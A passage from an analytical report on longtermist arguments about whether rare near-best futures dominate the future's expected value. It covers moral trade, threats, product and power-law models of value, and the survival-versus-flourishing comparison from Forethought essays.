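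The random-walk example supports OscarD to some extent, since a pull of only 1% per step keeps views from drifting far. But a persistent pull brings people close to the truth, not necessarily all the way to it, and on a fussy view, being close may not be enough. The pull also needs time, and it may never have its effect if evolutionary competition rather than deliberate choice shapes the future, if a false idea spreads that discourages people from questioning it, or if lock-in comes early.

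### Can a minority trade its way to a great future?

Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade is the most likely route to a mostly-great future if the target is narrow. Suppose only some people, perhaps as few as one in a million (about 8,000 people today), come to hold the correct view and want to spend most of their resources on it. They could still achieve a lot through moral trade, in which each side accepts an exchange because it makes the world better by its own moral view. Forethought's essay gives the example of Annie, who cares about recycling, and Bob, who cares about litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world has improved.

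Trade on a cosmic scale could produce much larger gains. Suppose that people with common-sense moral views control 99% of all resources and total utilitarians control 1%. The common-sense group thinks that a common-sense utopia filling the Milky Way would be nearly as good as any future could be. Without trade, the utilitarians get 1% of the 20 billion reachable galaxies and achieve about 1% of what is possible on their view. With trade, the common-sense group could take the whole Milky Way and the utilitarians could take all the other galaxies. Each side would then get a future very close to the best by its own standards, because the utilitarians would miss out on only one galaxy in 20 billion, while the common-sense group would give up galaxies it hardly cares about and no longer have to share the Milky Way.

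Groups can also gain from trade if they care about different kinds of planet, if one wants resources sooner than the other, or if one is more willing to bet on a distant galaxy that aliens may already have settled. Sometimes the same resources can satisfy two views. Hedonists and people who value wisdom might together create beings who are both blissful and wise. If each side would rate that society at 90% of its own ideal, both would prefer it to an even split that gives each 50%. AI could also enforce contracts and find bargains that nobody would notice today.

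The common-sense group makes a good trading partner because it has little use for most of the universe. In the discussion hosted by Tremlett, MacAskill observed that hardly anyone is now interested in how best to use resources beyond the solar system. This is discouraging for convergence but good for trade, since people will give up what they don't want for little in return. But their attitude may not last. Once everyone has a comfortable life, the wants that remain are those that can never be fully satisfied, so the wealth that might make people more generous could also make them worse trading partners. Altruists might therefore have to give up much less if they strike a bargain early.

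If both sides have linear views, they usually have little to gain from compromise. Each wants as many resources as possible for its own best use, and if the best uses are very specific and far better than anything else, a compromise will be poor by both standards. If two such groups hold equal shares and keep their own resources, each achieves 50% of what it wants. A joint project that each rates at 5% of its ideal would leave both worse off. Superficial similarity doesn't help. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe two believers who both value worship but worship different gods. Either would probably find it easier to bargain with an environmentalist than with the other believer.

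On a linear view, then, the outcome depends mostly on how many resources its supporters have compared with other people who want resources without limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill make a rough guess that if 1 in *N* people are altruists at the time of the bargain, altruists will make up about 10 in *N* of the people with roughly linear preferences of any kind. If all the altruists have linear preferences, this assumes that about one person in ten has such preferences and that the other nine can be satisfied with limited resources.

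If one person in 1,000 is an altruist, altruists would end up with about 1% of the reachable universe, ten times their share of the population. To get half of the reachable universe, they would have to be one person in 20. These estimates assume that everyone starts with equal resources and that the altruists all agree on how to use their share, so they are optimistic for any particular moral view. If wealth or reflection led everyone to want resources without limit, altruists would lose their tenfold advantage.

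### Threats

The ability to make binding agreements would also let people make binding threats. Suppose that Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can commit to mistreating many animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. If he refuses, the animals suffer, and if he gives in, Alice uses the resources for things he considers worthless. Either way, Bob would rather never have met her. People with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats themselves, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

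Threats that people do carry out could do far more damage. In Forethought's example, they take up 1% of all resources. If everyone uses the other 99% as well as possible, and each unit of bad cancels one unit of good, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If each unit of bad weighs 100 times as much as a unit of good, the future is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, slightly worse than extinction. With that second weighting, using just 0.5% of resources to carry out threats would put an otherwise perfect future just below the mostly-great threshold.

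Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that they haven't studied threats closely. There is little public research on threats, partly because researchers worry that spreading knowledge about them could make them more common. Most legal systems punish blackmail and recognise that people sometimes sign contracts under duress. But Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that a law excluding every value-destroying threat would be easy to write, or that groups with very different values would all accept it.

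The table gives their judgement of whether trade would lead to a mostly-great future, depending on which moral view is correct and whether people spend a small but meaningful share of resources on carrying out threats.

| Correct moral view | Some threats carried out | Threats prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, bads subtracted from goods first, bads not especially weighty | Likely | Likely |
| Bounded, bads subtracted from goods first, bads very weighty | Unlikely | Likely |
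| Bounded, goods and bads counted separately | Unlikely | Likely |
| Linear, bads not especially weighty | Unlikely unless others want compatible things | Unlikely unless others want compatible things |
| Linear, bads very weighty | Unlikely | Unlikely unless others want compatible things |

For futures in which people have prevented threats, the verdict on bounded views that count goods and bads separately looks too optimistic. If the limit is low, a single miserable star system can still remove half of the future's value. Cruelty, neglect or a failed experiment could cause that much misery without any threat, so trade would also have to eliminate nearly every other source of suffering. Even where trade could work, a small group might hold all the power and include nobody with the correct view, or a majority might ban what a minority values most.

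### What if nobody aims at the good?

Perhaps people who pursue what is best for themselves could produce a near-best future without intending to. People trading for their own benefit have made the world vastly richer, though few of them set out to do so. Similarly, wings evolved more than once because flying helped animals to reproduce, although no animal was trying to evolve them.

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe two assumptions under which future people might steer towards the best futures. The first is that the value of a future is the total wellbeing in it. The second is that anyone who has a good experience can tell that it is good, much as people in intense pain seem able to tell that it is bad. People looking for better lives might then all discover the same extraordinary experiences and fill the future with them. Moorhouse and MacAskill see some merit in these assumptions but don't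 think anyone should be confident in them. Even if both are right, the best experiences may be possible only for minds very unlike ours. A bat can't learn what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat. A selfish person has no reason to create a different kind of being to enjoy experiences they can't have themselves, unless they come to care less about remaining the same person.

Without those assumptions, self-interest is a worse guide. It gives people no reason to create additional happy lives that don't benefit them, and it may give them a reason to create digital servants whose lives go badly. People may also misjudge what is good for them. If hedonism is true, the best thing for someone might be to become a machine for generating bliss, which they might reasonably refuse to do.

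People might still produce some valuable things because they are useful. Almost any ambitious plan requires knowledge and engineering, and if these are good in themselves, the future will contain a lot of value that nobody was aiming at. But people usually produce less of something if they want it only as a means. Someone who buys books to be well read will own far fewer than someone who wants as many books as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore think such a future could be very good in absolute terms and still fall well short of a mostly great one.

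That conclusion applies to fussy views. On an easygoing view, self-interest might be enough to reach a near-best future, because rich and peaceful people who wanted good lives for themselves could build something like common-sense utopia.

### MacAskill's changing estimate

MacAskill (2026), in *Supplement*, uses Flourishing, or F, to mean the expected value of the future given survival, as a fraction of the value of a best feasible future. In *What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill put F below 1%. Some arguments about convergence and trade raised the estimate to nearly 10%, and studying them in more depth lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%. This estimate excludes s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Each 1% chance of a future as bad as the best feasible one is good would lower F by about one percentage point.

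These figures are judgements, not derived from data or from a model of how the future will go. Philosophical argument alone changed the estimate roughly tenfold, so further argument could change it substantially again.

F is between 5% and 10% if a linear view is correct, no threats interfere, the 10-in-*N* guess holds, and between one person in 200 and one in 100 holds the correct view and acts on it. People who expect more convergence should put F higher. For example, someone who sees a one-in-three chance that humanity will converge on the correct view and reach a mostly-great future should put it at about 17% or more, provided that the other possible futures are on balance no worse than extinction. Someone who expects reflection to make people's views diverge, and doubts that they will trade or keep threats under control, could reasonably put F below 1% or even below zero.

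### Keeping the ability to change course

In *Viatopia* (Forethought, January 2026), MacAskill proposes a goal for people who don't know which futures are best. A viatopia is a society that has not reached its final form but is heading for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. Similarly, people lost in the wilderness can climb to higher ground and look around before they know where they should end up. MacAskill contrasts this goal with designing an ideal society and aiming for it (utopianism), and with solving the most urgent problems one at a time. Utopian designs have a bad record. Solving problems one by one gives little guidance when many huge problems arrive together, and it may favour quick gains that make the best futures harder to reach.

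MacAskill's provisional list of what such a society would need includes material abundance, very little risk of catastrophe, and the ability to avoid war and benefit from trade. The society should also keep many futures possible, help people reflect on their values, and arrange public debate so that better arguments win over time.

These conditions would help with several of the problems that Moorhouse and MacAskill identify. People would have more time to reflect before making permanent decisions, and groups that still disagreed could bargain more easily. But a society that steers well will go where its members want, which may not be towards the best futures if they care mostly about themselves or if reflection leads them to incompatible goals. MacAskill also wants the arrangements to be hard to overturn, which would make it harder for later generations to correct mistakes in their design.

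## When do rare near-best futures carry the average?

MacAskill estimates that F, the value of the future given survival as a share of the best feasible future, averages 5–10%. By itself, this average supports the shortfall claim but not the concentration claim, that most of the expected value comes from rare near-best futures. To test the concentration claim, we need to know roughly how probability is spread over the whole range of values.

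### A product of factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill use a toy model to illustrate their idea that value is a product of many factors. In the model, several independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, are each equally likely to score anywhere between 0 and 1. A future with scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 has an average score of 0.78, but its value is the product of the scores, which is only 0.02. They compare this to a person whose life is going well in every way except for severe depression, and whose wellbeing may be closer to a typical person's than to that of someone with an exceptionally good life.

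Since each factor averages 1/2, the product of *N* factors averages 1/2^*N*. With five factors the mean is 1/32, or about 0.031, and three-quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034. Moorhouse and MacAskill define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile, which in this model is worth about 0.64. The value they give for it, about 0.48, is at the 99.9th percentile.

They don't calculate how much of the mean comes from the best futures, so the following calculations are this report's own, using their assumptions. If a factor *u* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then −ln *u* follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The value of a whole future is the product of *N* such factors, so minus its logarithm is the sum of *N* such terms, which follows a Gamma(*N*, 1) distribution. A future is worth more than *x* when this sum is below *t* = −ln *x*, so the proportion of futures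 worth more than *x* is the probability that a Gamma(*N*, 1) variable is below *t*.

Each future's contribution to the mean is its probability weighted by its value, which is e^−*s* when the sum is *s*. The gamma density is proportional to *s*^(*N*−1) e^−*s*, so the weighted density is proportional to *s*^(*N*−1) e^−2*s*. A Gamma(*N*, 1) variable divided by 2 has this density, so the share of the mean from futures above *x* is the probability that Gamma(*N*, 1) is below 2*t*.

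With five factors, the top tenth of futures supply about 54% of the mean. But the top tenth starts at a value of only 0.09, so many of these futures are far worse than the best. Mostly-great futures, those above 0.32 (half of 0.64), make up 0.6% of futures and supply only about 8% of the mean. About one future in 3,800 is near-best, and these supply 0.5% of the mean. F is 4.9%, roughly the bottom of MacAskill's range. So in the model that Moorhouse and MacAskill use to illustrate the shortfall claim, that claim is true but the concentration claim is false.

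Five is an arbitrary number, and their list of possible moral mistakes is much longer. The table shows what happens with more factors.

| Number of factors | F | Proportion of futures that are mostly great | Share of the mean from mostly-great futures | Share of the mean from futures above the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.6% | 8% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 0.08% | 7% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 0.16% | 0.03% | 21% | 12% |
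| 40 | 0.08% | 0.02% | 68% | 60% |

Going from five factors to ten makes F much smaller but doesn't make the mean depend more on mostly-great futures. With forty factors the concentration claim is true, but mainly because one future in ten thousand beats the benchmark, and those futures are worth, on average, about five times as much as a best feasible future. That many factors also make F less than a fiftieth of the lowest figure in MacAskill's range, so someone who accepts that range can't defend the concentration claim by adding more independent factors.

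The result also depends on the assumption that the factors are independent. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well is probably more likely to get population ethics right too. In the extreme case, all five factors always have the same score *u*, so the future is worth *u*^5. F then rises to about 17%, and mostly-great futures account for 56% of it. But these futures make up 13% of all futures, so they are no longer rare.

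### Power laws and peaks

A power law can concentrate value much more. The chance of a value above *v* is proportional to *v*^−*a*, so a smaller exponent *a* means a heavier tail. If *a* is above 1, the top fraction *q* of futures holds *q*^(1−1/*a*) of the total value. This is because, if the lowest possible value is *m*, the top fraction *q* starts at *m* × *q*^(−1/*a*), and the average value above any threshold is *a*/(*a* − 1) times the threshold. The overall mean is therefore *a*/(*a* − 1) times *m*, and the top fraction contributes *q* × *q*^(−1/*a*) of it, which equals *q*^(1−1/*a*).

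If the exponent *a* is 2, the best 1% of futures hold 10% of the expected value. They hold 22% if *a* is 1.5 and 66% if *a* is 1.1, in which case the best 0.01% alone hold 43%. Evidence about the value of the future is far too weak to distinguish an exponent of 1.1 from one of 1.5.

A limit on the best possible outcome also makes a large difference. As *A Smooth Transformation of Pseudo-Power Laws* points out, a quantity with a known upper bound doesn't strictly follow a power law, and mathematical results about power laws don't automatically apply to it. If *a* is 1.1 but physical limits cap every future that would have exceeded the benchmark at the benchmark's value of 1, the share of the mean from mostly-great futures falls from 46% to 12%, because most of the concentration came from futures that the limit rules out.

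The distribution of value could instead have two peaks. Suppose there is a 7% chance of a future worth 0.9, and every other future is worth 0.01. Then F is 0.07 × 0.9 + 0.93 × 0.01, or about 7%. This is in MacAskill's range and not far from the product model's 4.9%, but now near-best futures supply about 87% of the expected value.

The concentration claim therefore limits how rare near-best futures can be. If F is 8% and near-best futures supply half of it, they contribute 0.04. Each is worth at least 0.9, so if none is worth more than 1, their total probability must be between 4% and 4.4%. That is low, but far higher than the probability of reaching one particular arrangement of matter by chance. If near-best futures had a probability of only one in ten thousand, they would have to be worth 400 on average to contribute as much.

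A future could be far better than the benchmark, which is only a percentile. If the best use of matter is something like hedonium and hardly anybody ever wants it, even the 99.99th-percentile future might contain almost none, and a still rarer future could be hundreds of times better. But anyone who relies on such futures has to say how likely they are. *Good v. Optimal Futures*, a forum post, starts from the intuition that good futures differ in value by many orders of magnitude, considers whether people should therefore aim at the very best ones, and concludes that this reasoning may be flawed. Such differences are not enough by themselves, because a future a thousand times better than another contributes less to the average if it is more than a thousand times less likely.

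### Is long-run value nearly binary?

The distribution of future value would naturally have two peaks if middling long-run outcomes were unlikely, as Bostrom's Maxipok rule assumes. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls the strict form of this assumption Dichotomy, which holds that nothing people do now can lead to a future that isn't near one of the two peaks. MacAskill and Assadi reject Dichotomy but set out three ways to defend it.

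Near-best futures could account for most of the expected value if good civilisations keep improving. Bostrom has suggested that "many sufficiently good future civilizations would over time asymptote to the optimal track". MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape. On this view, any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve 90%. This depends on moral convergence, but a ruler who lived forever could learn what was best and ignore it. Even if Bostrom is right, near-best futures wouldn't be rare if most surviving civilisations reached one.

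The second defence is that value has a low upper limit, which many different futures could approach. That would also make near-best futures common, but this defence faces the problems with bounded views.

The third is that the best uses of resources are vastly better than nearly all others. Unless a civilisation makes the best thing, which MacAskill and Assadi call "valorium", almost everything it does is worthless by comparison. They test a precise version of this idea, in which other worthwhile uses average less than a thousandth of the value of the best ones.

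Psychology offers some evidence against such extreme differences. The perceived intensity of light, sound and weight rises roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, so each tenfold increase in the stimulus adds about the same amount to the sensation. Some research suggests that pleasant feelings behave similarly. But this pattern might hold only within each kind of experience. Holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, but holding a baby may still be many orders of magnitude better than eating ice cream.

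Intuitions about hypothetical choices also give some evidence. Suppose someone can choose between ten years that are always as good as the best experiences of their life and a gamble. The gamble gives a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience possible for any being, and otherwise ten years that are neither good nor bad. In another version, the gamble is replaced by three days of the best possible experience, followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. *Beyond Existential Risk* reports the intuition that the first option is better in both versions, or at least not clearly worse. That suggests the best possible experience is not a thousand times better than the best human one. The second version is more useful because it involves no risk, but people may be unable to imagine what they would be turning down.

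MacAskill and Assadi's stronger argument against Dichotomy is that different groups may divide up the universe, even if valorium is a thousand times better than everything else. If a group that makes valorium controls 30% of the resources, the future is worth about 0.3 on a linear view. Value can then be anywhere between the two peaks.

This division can also remove the concentration of value in rare futures. In a modified version of the two-peaked example, a hundred equal-sized groups each have an independent 7% chance of using their resources well enough to score 0.9, and otherwise score 0.01. F is still about 7%, but about 95% of futures are now worth between 0.03 and 0.12, and the chance of a near-best future is practically zero. Most of the value comes from a few groups within each future rather than from a few futures. If the groups influenced each other, they would succeed or fail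 together more often, which would restore some of the concentration.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's own reasoning about moral trade suggests that the universe would be divided among groups with different values. If altruists with the correct linear view usually end up with 5–10% of it, F is 5–10% because most futures contain a modest amount of the best thing. If F is that high because of a small chance that nearly everyone converges on the correct view, near-best futures account for most of the average. MacAskill gives a single figure for F, which is compatible with either explanation.

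Uncertainty about the distribution's shape also weakens the case for binary value. MacAskill and Assadi point out that averaging a two-peaked distribution with a differently shaped one leaves some probability outside the peaks. This weakens the concentration claim less than it weakens Dichotomy. If someone gives equal credence to the two-peaked example and the five-factor product model, near-best futures have a probability of only about 3.5% but contribute about 52% of the average value. The two-peaked model has the larger effect on this result because it makes near-best futures much more likely.

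A defender of Dichotomy could reply that the best outcomes are much better if Dichotomy is true, so it should have more influence on the average. MacAskill and Assadi think this reasoning goes too far. Someone who gives extra weight to the view that the best uses are a thousand times better than the rest should also consider a view on which they are 100,000 times better, then one on which they are ten billion times better. If each view in a series has stakes a hundred times higher than the last but is only ten times less likely, each adds ten times as much to the average as the one before, and the total grows without limit.

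### When there is no average

*The unexpected value of the future* (Wilkinson 2022) argues that something like this happens even if we are certain about ethics. Wilkinson assumes that lives matter equally whenever they occur, that an outcome's value is the sum of the values of the lives in it, and that people should compare options by expected value. Under these assumptions, and given what we know about the future, its expected value may not exist.

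The Pasadena game has no expected value, even though every possible outcome is finite. It pays 2 with probability 1/2, −2 with probability 1/4, 8/3 with probability 1/8, and so on, with alternating gains and losses that grow in size. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on, which adds up to about 0.69 in that order. If each positive term is followed by two negative ones, the same terms add up to about 0.35, and other orders can give any total. Since the outcomes have no natural order, there is no reason to treat one of these totals as the expected value.

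Perhaps nobody will ever play such a game, so Wilkinson relies on a model of how civilisation might spread. After some distant date, about which we have no useful evidence, humanity lives in isolated clusters, perhaps in galaxies that the expansion of space has carried out of each other's reach. In any period each cluster may die out or found another, with founding at least as likely as dying out. Total value depends on the clusters' combined lifespan and on whether an average year in one of them is good or bad.

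Wilkinson replaces the resulting distribution with a simpler one called the Aquila game. For large amounts of value, its probability density is proportional to 1/*v*^1.5. The chance of exceeding *v* is then proportional to 1/√*v*, so exceeding a value a hundred times larger is only ten times less likely. This is a power law with an exponent of 1/2, which is too low for the mean to be finite. The good futures contribute positive infinity to the expected value and the bad ones contribute negative infinity, so the expected value is undefined.

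In the underlying model, this tail of finite values arises only if the rates of founding a cluster and dying out are equal. If the founding rate is higher, the clusters may never die out, making total value infinite, a case Wilkinson sets aside. But someone who is unsure of the two rates, and spreads probability smoothly over cases where they are nearly equal, still gets a density that shrinks only as 1/*v*^2, which is also too slow for the expected value to exist. Wilkinson's conclusion therefore doesn't require the rates to be exactly equal.

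Wilkinson considers three objections: growth might not be able to continue forever, a single disaster might strike every cluster at once, and people will probably try to make life good rather than bad. Wilkinson replies to the first two that we can't rule out the physics the model needs, and even a tiny probability that the model is right leaves the overall expected value undefined. People's efforts to make life good would skew the distribution, but each tail would still add up to infinity.

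If Wilkinson is right, expected value can't rank any two options, including two that lead to identical prospects. Someone relying on it could not conclude that eating Sugar Puffs or Frosties for breakfast is equally good for the future, or that it is better to save a child's life, reduce the risk of extinction or improve political institutions. Wilkinson treats this as a reason to repair the theory and proposes an extension that can compare such options and still supports longtermism. Another response is to adopt risk aversion, which reduces the influence of extreme outcomes.

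A best feasible future still exists in Wilkinson's model, because a distribution has a 99.99th percentile even if it has no mean. But F doesn't exist, and neither does the share of the average that comes from near-best futures. Moorhouse and MacAskill avoid this problem by assuming that humanity can reach only a finite set of galaxies. MacAskill and Assadi think physical limits almost certainly cap how much value a unit of resources can produce. These assumptions are sensible for comparing realistic futures, but Wilkinson's argument applies if there is even a tiny chance that they are wrong.

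### When the worst futures carry the average

The product model also leaves out futures worse than extinction, since none of its factors can be negative. Suppose one of the five factors is how happy or miserable most minds are, and it is distributed evenly from −1 to 1. The mean value of the future is then 0. Doing well on the other four factors can now make the future worse, because a vast, lasting and efficient civilisation does more harm if its people are miserable.

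Shares of the average are also misleading when some futures have negative value. If good futures contribute 0.08, with 0.04 of that from near-best ones, and bad futures contribute −0.06, the average is 0.02 and near-best futures supply 200% of it. Comparing the contributions directly is clearer, because it shows that bad futures subtract more than near-best ones add.

The worst futures could matter this much even if they are very unlikely. In draft work, MacAskill estimates that under moral uncertainty bads should get between four and ten times as much weight as goods. A future that produced suffering as efficiently as the best feasible future produces good would then be worth between −4 and −10. A 2% chance of such a future would cancel an F of 8% at the lower weight, and a 0.8% chance would cancel it at the higher weight. On views that limit how good the future can be but not how bad, a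 far smaller chance would be enough.

There are reasons to expect the lower tail to be thinner. MacAskill thinks people will produce bad things less often than they miss chances to produce good ones. MacAskill and Assadi expect some people to try to maximise the good and far fewer to try to maximise the bad. Wilkinson expects future people to aim for happy descendants and to succeed more often than they would by chance. But people can cause a lot of suffering without wanting it for its own sake, for example by carrying out threats or neglecting digital minds.

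In humans, extreme pain is much easier to cause than extreme joy. *Beyond Existential Risk* attributes this to evolution. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a few minutes, but it can't gain nearly as much in that time, so natural selection made pain more urgent than pleasure. Minds that people design need not have this bias, and their joys might be as intense as the worst suffering. This is a reason to doubt that bads are always easier to produce than goods, but it gives no estimate of how often people will produce either.

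The concentration claim therefore holds only if very bad futures are rare and near-best futures are likely enough. We can't tell from a single figure for F whether very bad futures are rare, because many mixtures of good and bad futures have the same average.

### Acting as if people could converge

If near-best futures do carry the average, it matters which worlds they are in. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe three scenarios for how widely moral convergence would extend under good conditions:

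- Almost nobody converges with anyone who started with different preferences.
- Humans generally converge with each other, but not with aliens or AIs.
- A reasonably high fraction of humans, aliens and AIs converge.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think the first and third are more likely than the second, which many people believe. If the best futures are a very narrow target, the preferences that humans happen to share are too vague to lead them all to it. Something else would have to bring them to agree, such as much stronger arguments for the correct view or something in good experiences that makes people recognise them as good, and it would probably affect other thinking beings too. This inference is weaker if the target is broad, because shared human preferences could then be enough to bring people close to it.

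The first scenario seems to favour seeking personal power, because if nobody else will ever share your values, the future will be good by your standards only to the extent that you control it. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply with an example. Someone has a billionth of the world's power, and the future is on course to be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be worth if they had all the power. If they multiply their power by a hundred over a lifetime, the future will be worth a millionth of that maximum, a gain of about one part in a million.

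In the third scenario, suppose the chance of survival is 80% and F is 10%. Raising the chance of survival by one part in 100,000 adds 0.00001 × 0.1, or one part in a million, to expected value. Raising F by one part in a million adds nearly as much. Moorhouse and MacAskill think someone who devotes their life to either problem can do better than this, so they recommend acting mainly on the assumption that broad convergence is possible.

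Most of the expected value could lie in the third scenario even if it were very unlikely. By this person's standards, and if value is comparable across the scenarios, a surviving future is worth 0.1 in the third scenario and 0.00000001 in the first. If they gave the third scenario a one-in-a-million chance and the first nearly all the remaining probability, the third would still supply about 91% of the expected value.

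But what they should do depends on how much difference they can make, not on how much value a scenario already has. At those odds, even raising F from 10% to 100% in the third scenario would add less than one part in a million to the expected value, so seeking power would add more. If they gave the third scenario a 10% chance and the first 90%, their work would have to improve the third by more than nine parts in a million to beat seeking power. That may well be achievable, but the argument works only if broad convergence is a serious possibility.

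This argument against seeking power also fails for people who are already extremely powerful, as Moorhouse and MacAskill concede in a footnote. Someone who could go from controlling 1% of the world to controlling half of it would gain far more than one part in a million in the first scenario. For such people, the case against seeking power has to rest on other grounds, such as the wrong of dominating others or the chance that their own values are mistaken.

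MacAskill gives a second reason, which the essay calls much more debatable, for focusing on the third scenario. MacAskill expects to end up caring about what happens on a cosmic scale if broad convergence is possible, but to have preferences closer to common sense if it isn't, in which case less is at stake. Someone with such preferences might also get most of what they want from an ordinary good future, without having to control it.

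## Does improving the future matter more than making sure there is one?

The choice between work on survival and work on improving the future depends on the average value of the futures in which humanity survives, not on whether that average comes from a few near-best futures or many mediocre ones. Improving the future could therefore matter more than ensuring survival even if most expected value doesn't lie in rare near-best futures. In Forethought's *Supplement*, MacAskill and Philip Trammell combine this average with the chance of survival to estimate how much value each kind of work could add.

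### Surviving times flourishing

MacAskill and Trammell define the value of the future as the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe. They set aside everything before 2100, because longtermists think nearly all the value at stake comes later. If humanity doesn't survive this century, the value of the future is 0, so the expected value is the probability of surviving this century multiplied by the expected value given survival.

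Humanity could also survive this century and die out soon afterwards. Let *q* be the probability that a civilisation that survives this century lasts for something like another billion years. A civilisation that doesn't last produces almost nothing by comparison, so the expected value is roughly the probability of surviving this century, times *q*, times the expected value of a future that lasts. MacAskill and Trammell assume that nobody today can change *q*. Multiplying the value of every option by the same number doesn't change which option is best, so they drop it:

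expected value ≈ S × F

S, or Surviving, is the probability that nothing this century locks in a future of near-zero value, meaning one within 0.1 percentage points of 0. F, or Flourishing, is the expected value given survival, as before. If an AI takes over and fills the galaxies with worthless objects, that counts as not surviving, even if the AI lasts for billions of years. If the AI creates 5% of the best feasible value, that counts as survival and lowers F. Futures full of suffering also lower F. MacAskill and Trammell admit that this division can be unintuitive, but they couldn't find a better one. They also assume that F is positive, since raising S would make things worse if F were negative.

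### How much is there to gain?

Suppose that the probability of survival (S) is 0.8 and that the expected value of the future if we survive (F) is 0.1, where 1 is the best feasible value. The overall expected value is then 0.08. Removing all risk to survival would raise it to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Perfecting the future without reducing the risk would raise it to 0.8, a gain of 0.72. By this measure, the shortfall in F is 36 times as large a problem as the risk to survival. The ratio is the same for equal proportional progress, because removing 1% of the risk gains 0.0002 and recovering 1% of the shortfall gains 0.0072.

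In general, the ratio is S(1 − F) / [F(1 − S)], which is the odds of survival, S/(1 − S), divided by F/(1 − F). It is above 1 whenever S is greater than F. Even someone who gives humanity a 50% chance of surviving would see survival as the larger problem only if they put F above 0.5.

| S | F | Gain from removing all risk | Gain from perfecting the future | Ratio | Ratio for one percentage point of each |
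|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 17.5% | 32.5% | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 2% | 72% | 36 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.25% | 90% | 361 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01% | 98% | 9,801 | 99 |

MacAskill and Trammell treat any ratio from 1.9 to 9,801 as reasonable. They lean towards the higher end and settle on about 100.

The ratio also depends on what counts as survival. Suppose S is 0.8 because there is a 1% chance that intelligent life from Earth ends and a 19% chance that a worthless AI civilisation replaces humanity. Someone who counts that replacement as survival would put S at 0.99 and F at about 0.081. The expected value is still 0.08, but the ratio rises from 36 to about 1,100. MacAskill and Trammell say they don't want to win the argument by relabelling work against AI takeover, and their definition counts a worthless takeover as a failure to survive.

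### Where should the next dollar go?

Nobody expects to perfect the future, so the 72% at stake is more than anyone could gain in practice. A small increase in S adds value equal to that increase times F, and a small increase in F adds value equal to that increase times S. With S at 0.8 and F at 0.1, an hour of work on survival does more good than an hour on flourishing if it raises S by more than eight times as much as the other hour would raise F. Suppose a billion dollars could raise S by 1 percentage point or F by 0.1 points. Spending it on survival would gain 0.1% of the best feasible value, and spending it on flourishing would gain 0.08%, even though flourishing is the larger problem by a factor of 36.

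MacAskill and Trammell therefore also consider how neglected each problem is and how tractable it is, meaning how much progress extra resources would bring. They estimate that flourishing has about 100 times the scale of survival and is 10 to 100 times more neglected, but is 10 to 100 times less tractable. Taken literally, these figures make extra work on flourishing at least 10 times as valuable as extra work on survival, and about 100 times as valuable if neglectedness and tractability cancel out, as they think. They conclude, much more cautiously, that the two kinds of work deserve roughly similar priority. That seems sensible, because all three figures are guesses and they call tractability the least certain.

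One critic thinks the essays understate their own conclusion, because if the value of the future is a product of hundreds of factors, F could be as low as 10^−20, and improving the future would probably matter more than survival even if it were extremely difficult. But in that model, survival is another factor. Suppose 66 independent factors each average one half, which makes F about 10^−20. Perfecting one of them would double the expected value, while raising S from 0.8 to 1 would increase it by a quarter. The total shortfall is enormous, but nobody could recover much of it without fixing dozens of factors. The critic's conclusion therefore holds only if a single change could fix nearly all of them together, such as giving control to people with exactly the right values.

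### Which world gets saved?

Multiplying S by F to estimate the value of preventing a catastrophe assumes that the world saved is as promising as any other. *Which World Gets Saved* (Trammell, 2018) questions this assumption. Suppose we don't know whether people will become ever more peaceful or will keep returning to war and torture. An asteroid is equally likely to hit either kind of world, so deflecting it saves an average future. Preventing a nuclear war is more likely to save a violent world, because a peaceful one would probably not have needed saving. If violent futures are worse than extinction, preventing nuclear war could do harm.

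A commenter replied that much of the danger of nuclear war comes from accidents, which can happen in peaceful worlds too. Trammell agreed that preventing nuclear war might therefore not be very different from deflecting an asteroid.

The *Supplement* gives an example with numbers. The world is equally likely to be well run, with flourishing at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with flourishing at 1% and a 38% risk. The averages are 10% for flourishing and 20% for risk. Now suppose that someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. The probability that this world is badly run is 0.38/(0.38 + 0.02), or 95%, so the expected value of its future is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%. Preventing a catastrophe is then worth about a fifth of what it seemed to be worth, and removing all risk would gain only 0.38% of the best feasible value instead of 2%. (Strictly, F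 in this example is about 12%, because it averages over surviving worlds and well-run worlds survive more often.)

MacAskill and Trammell see no strong reason to expect the reverse effect, that worlds somebody has improved are less likely to survive. The effect on rescued worlds can be stronger than in the example. If dangerous worlds are also more likely to contain threats and vast suffering, a rescued future could be worse than extinction even when the average surviving future is good.

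They also give a counterexample. Nobody knows how much ability an AI can get from a given amount of computation. If it can get a great deal, AI will become dangerous sooner and the risk of a takeover will be higher. But the same computation could then also produce more value, so worlds rescued from a takeover would tend to be those with more potential value. If we reverse the pairing in the example, so that the 38% risk goes with the better future, the expected value of a rescued world is 18.1% rather than 1.9%.

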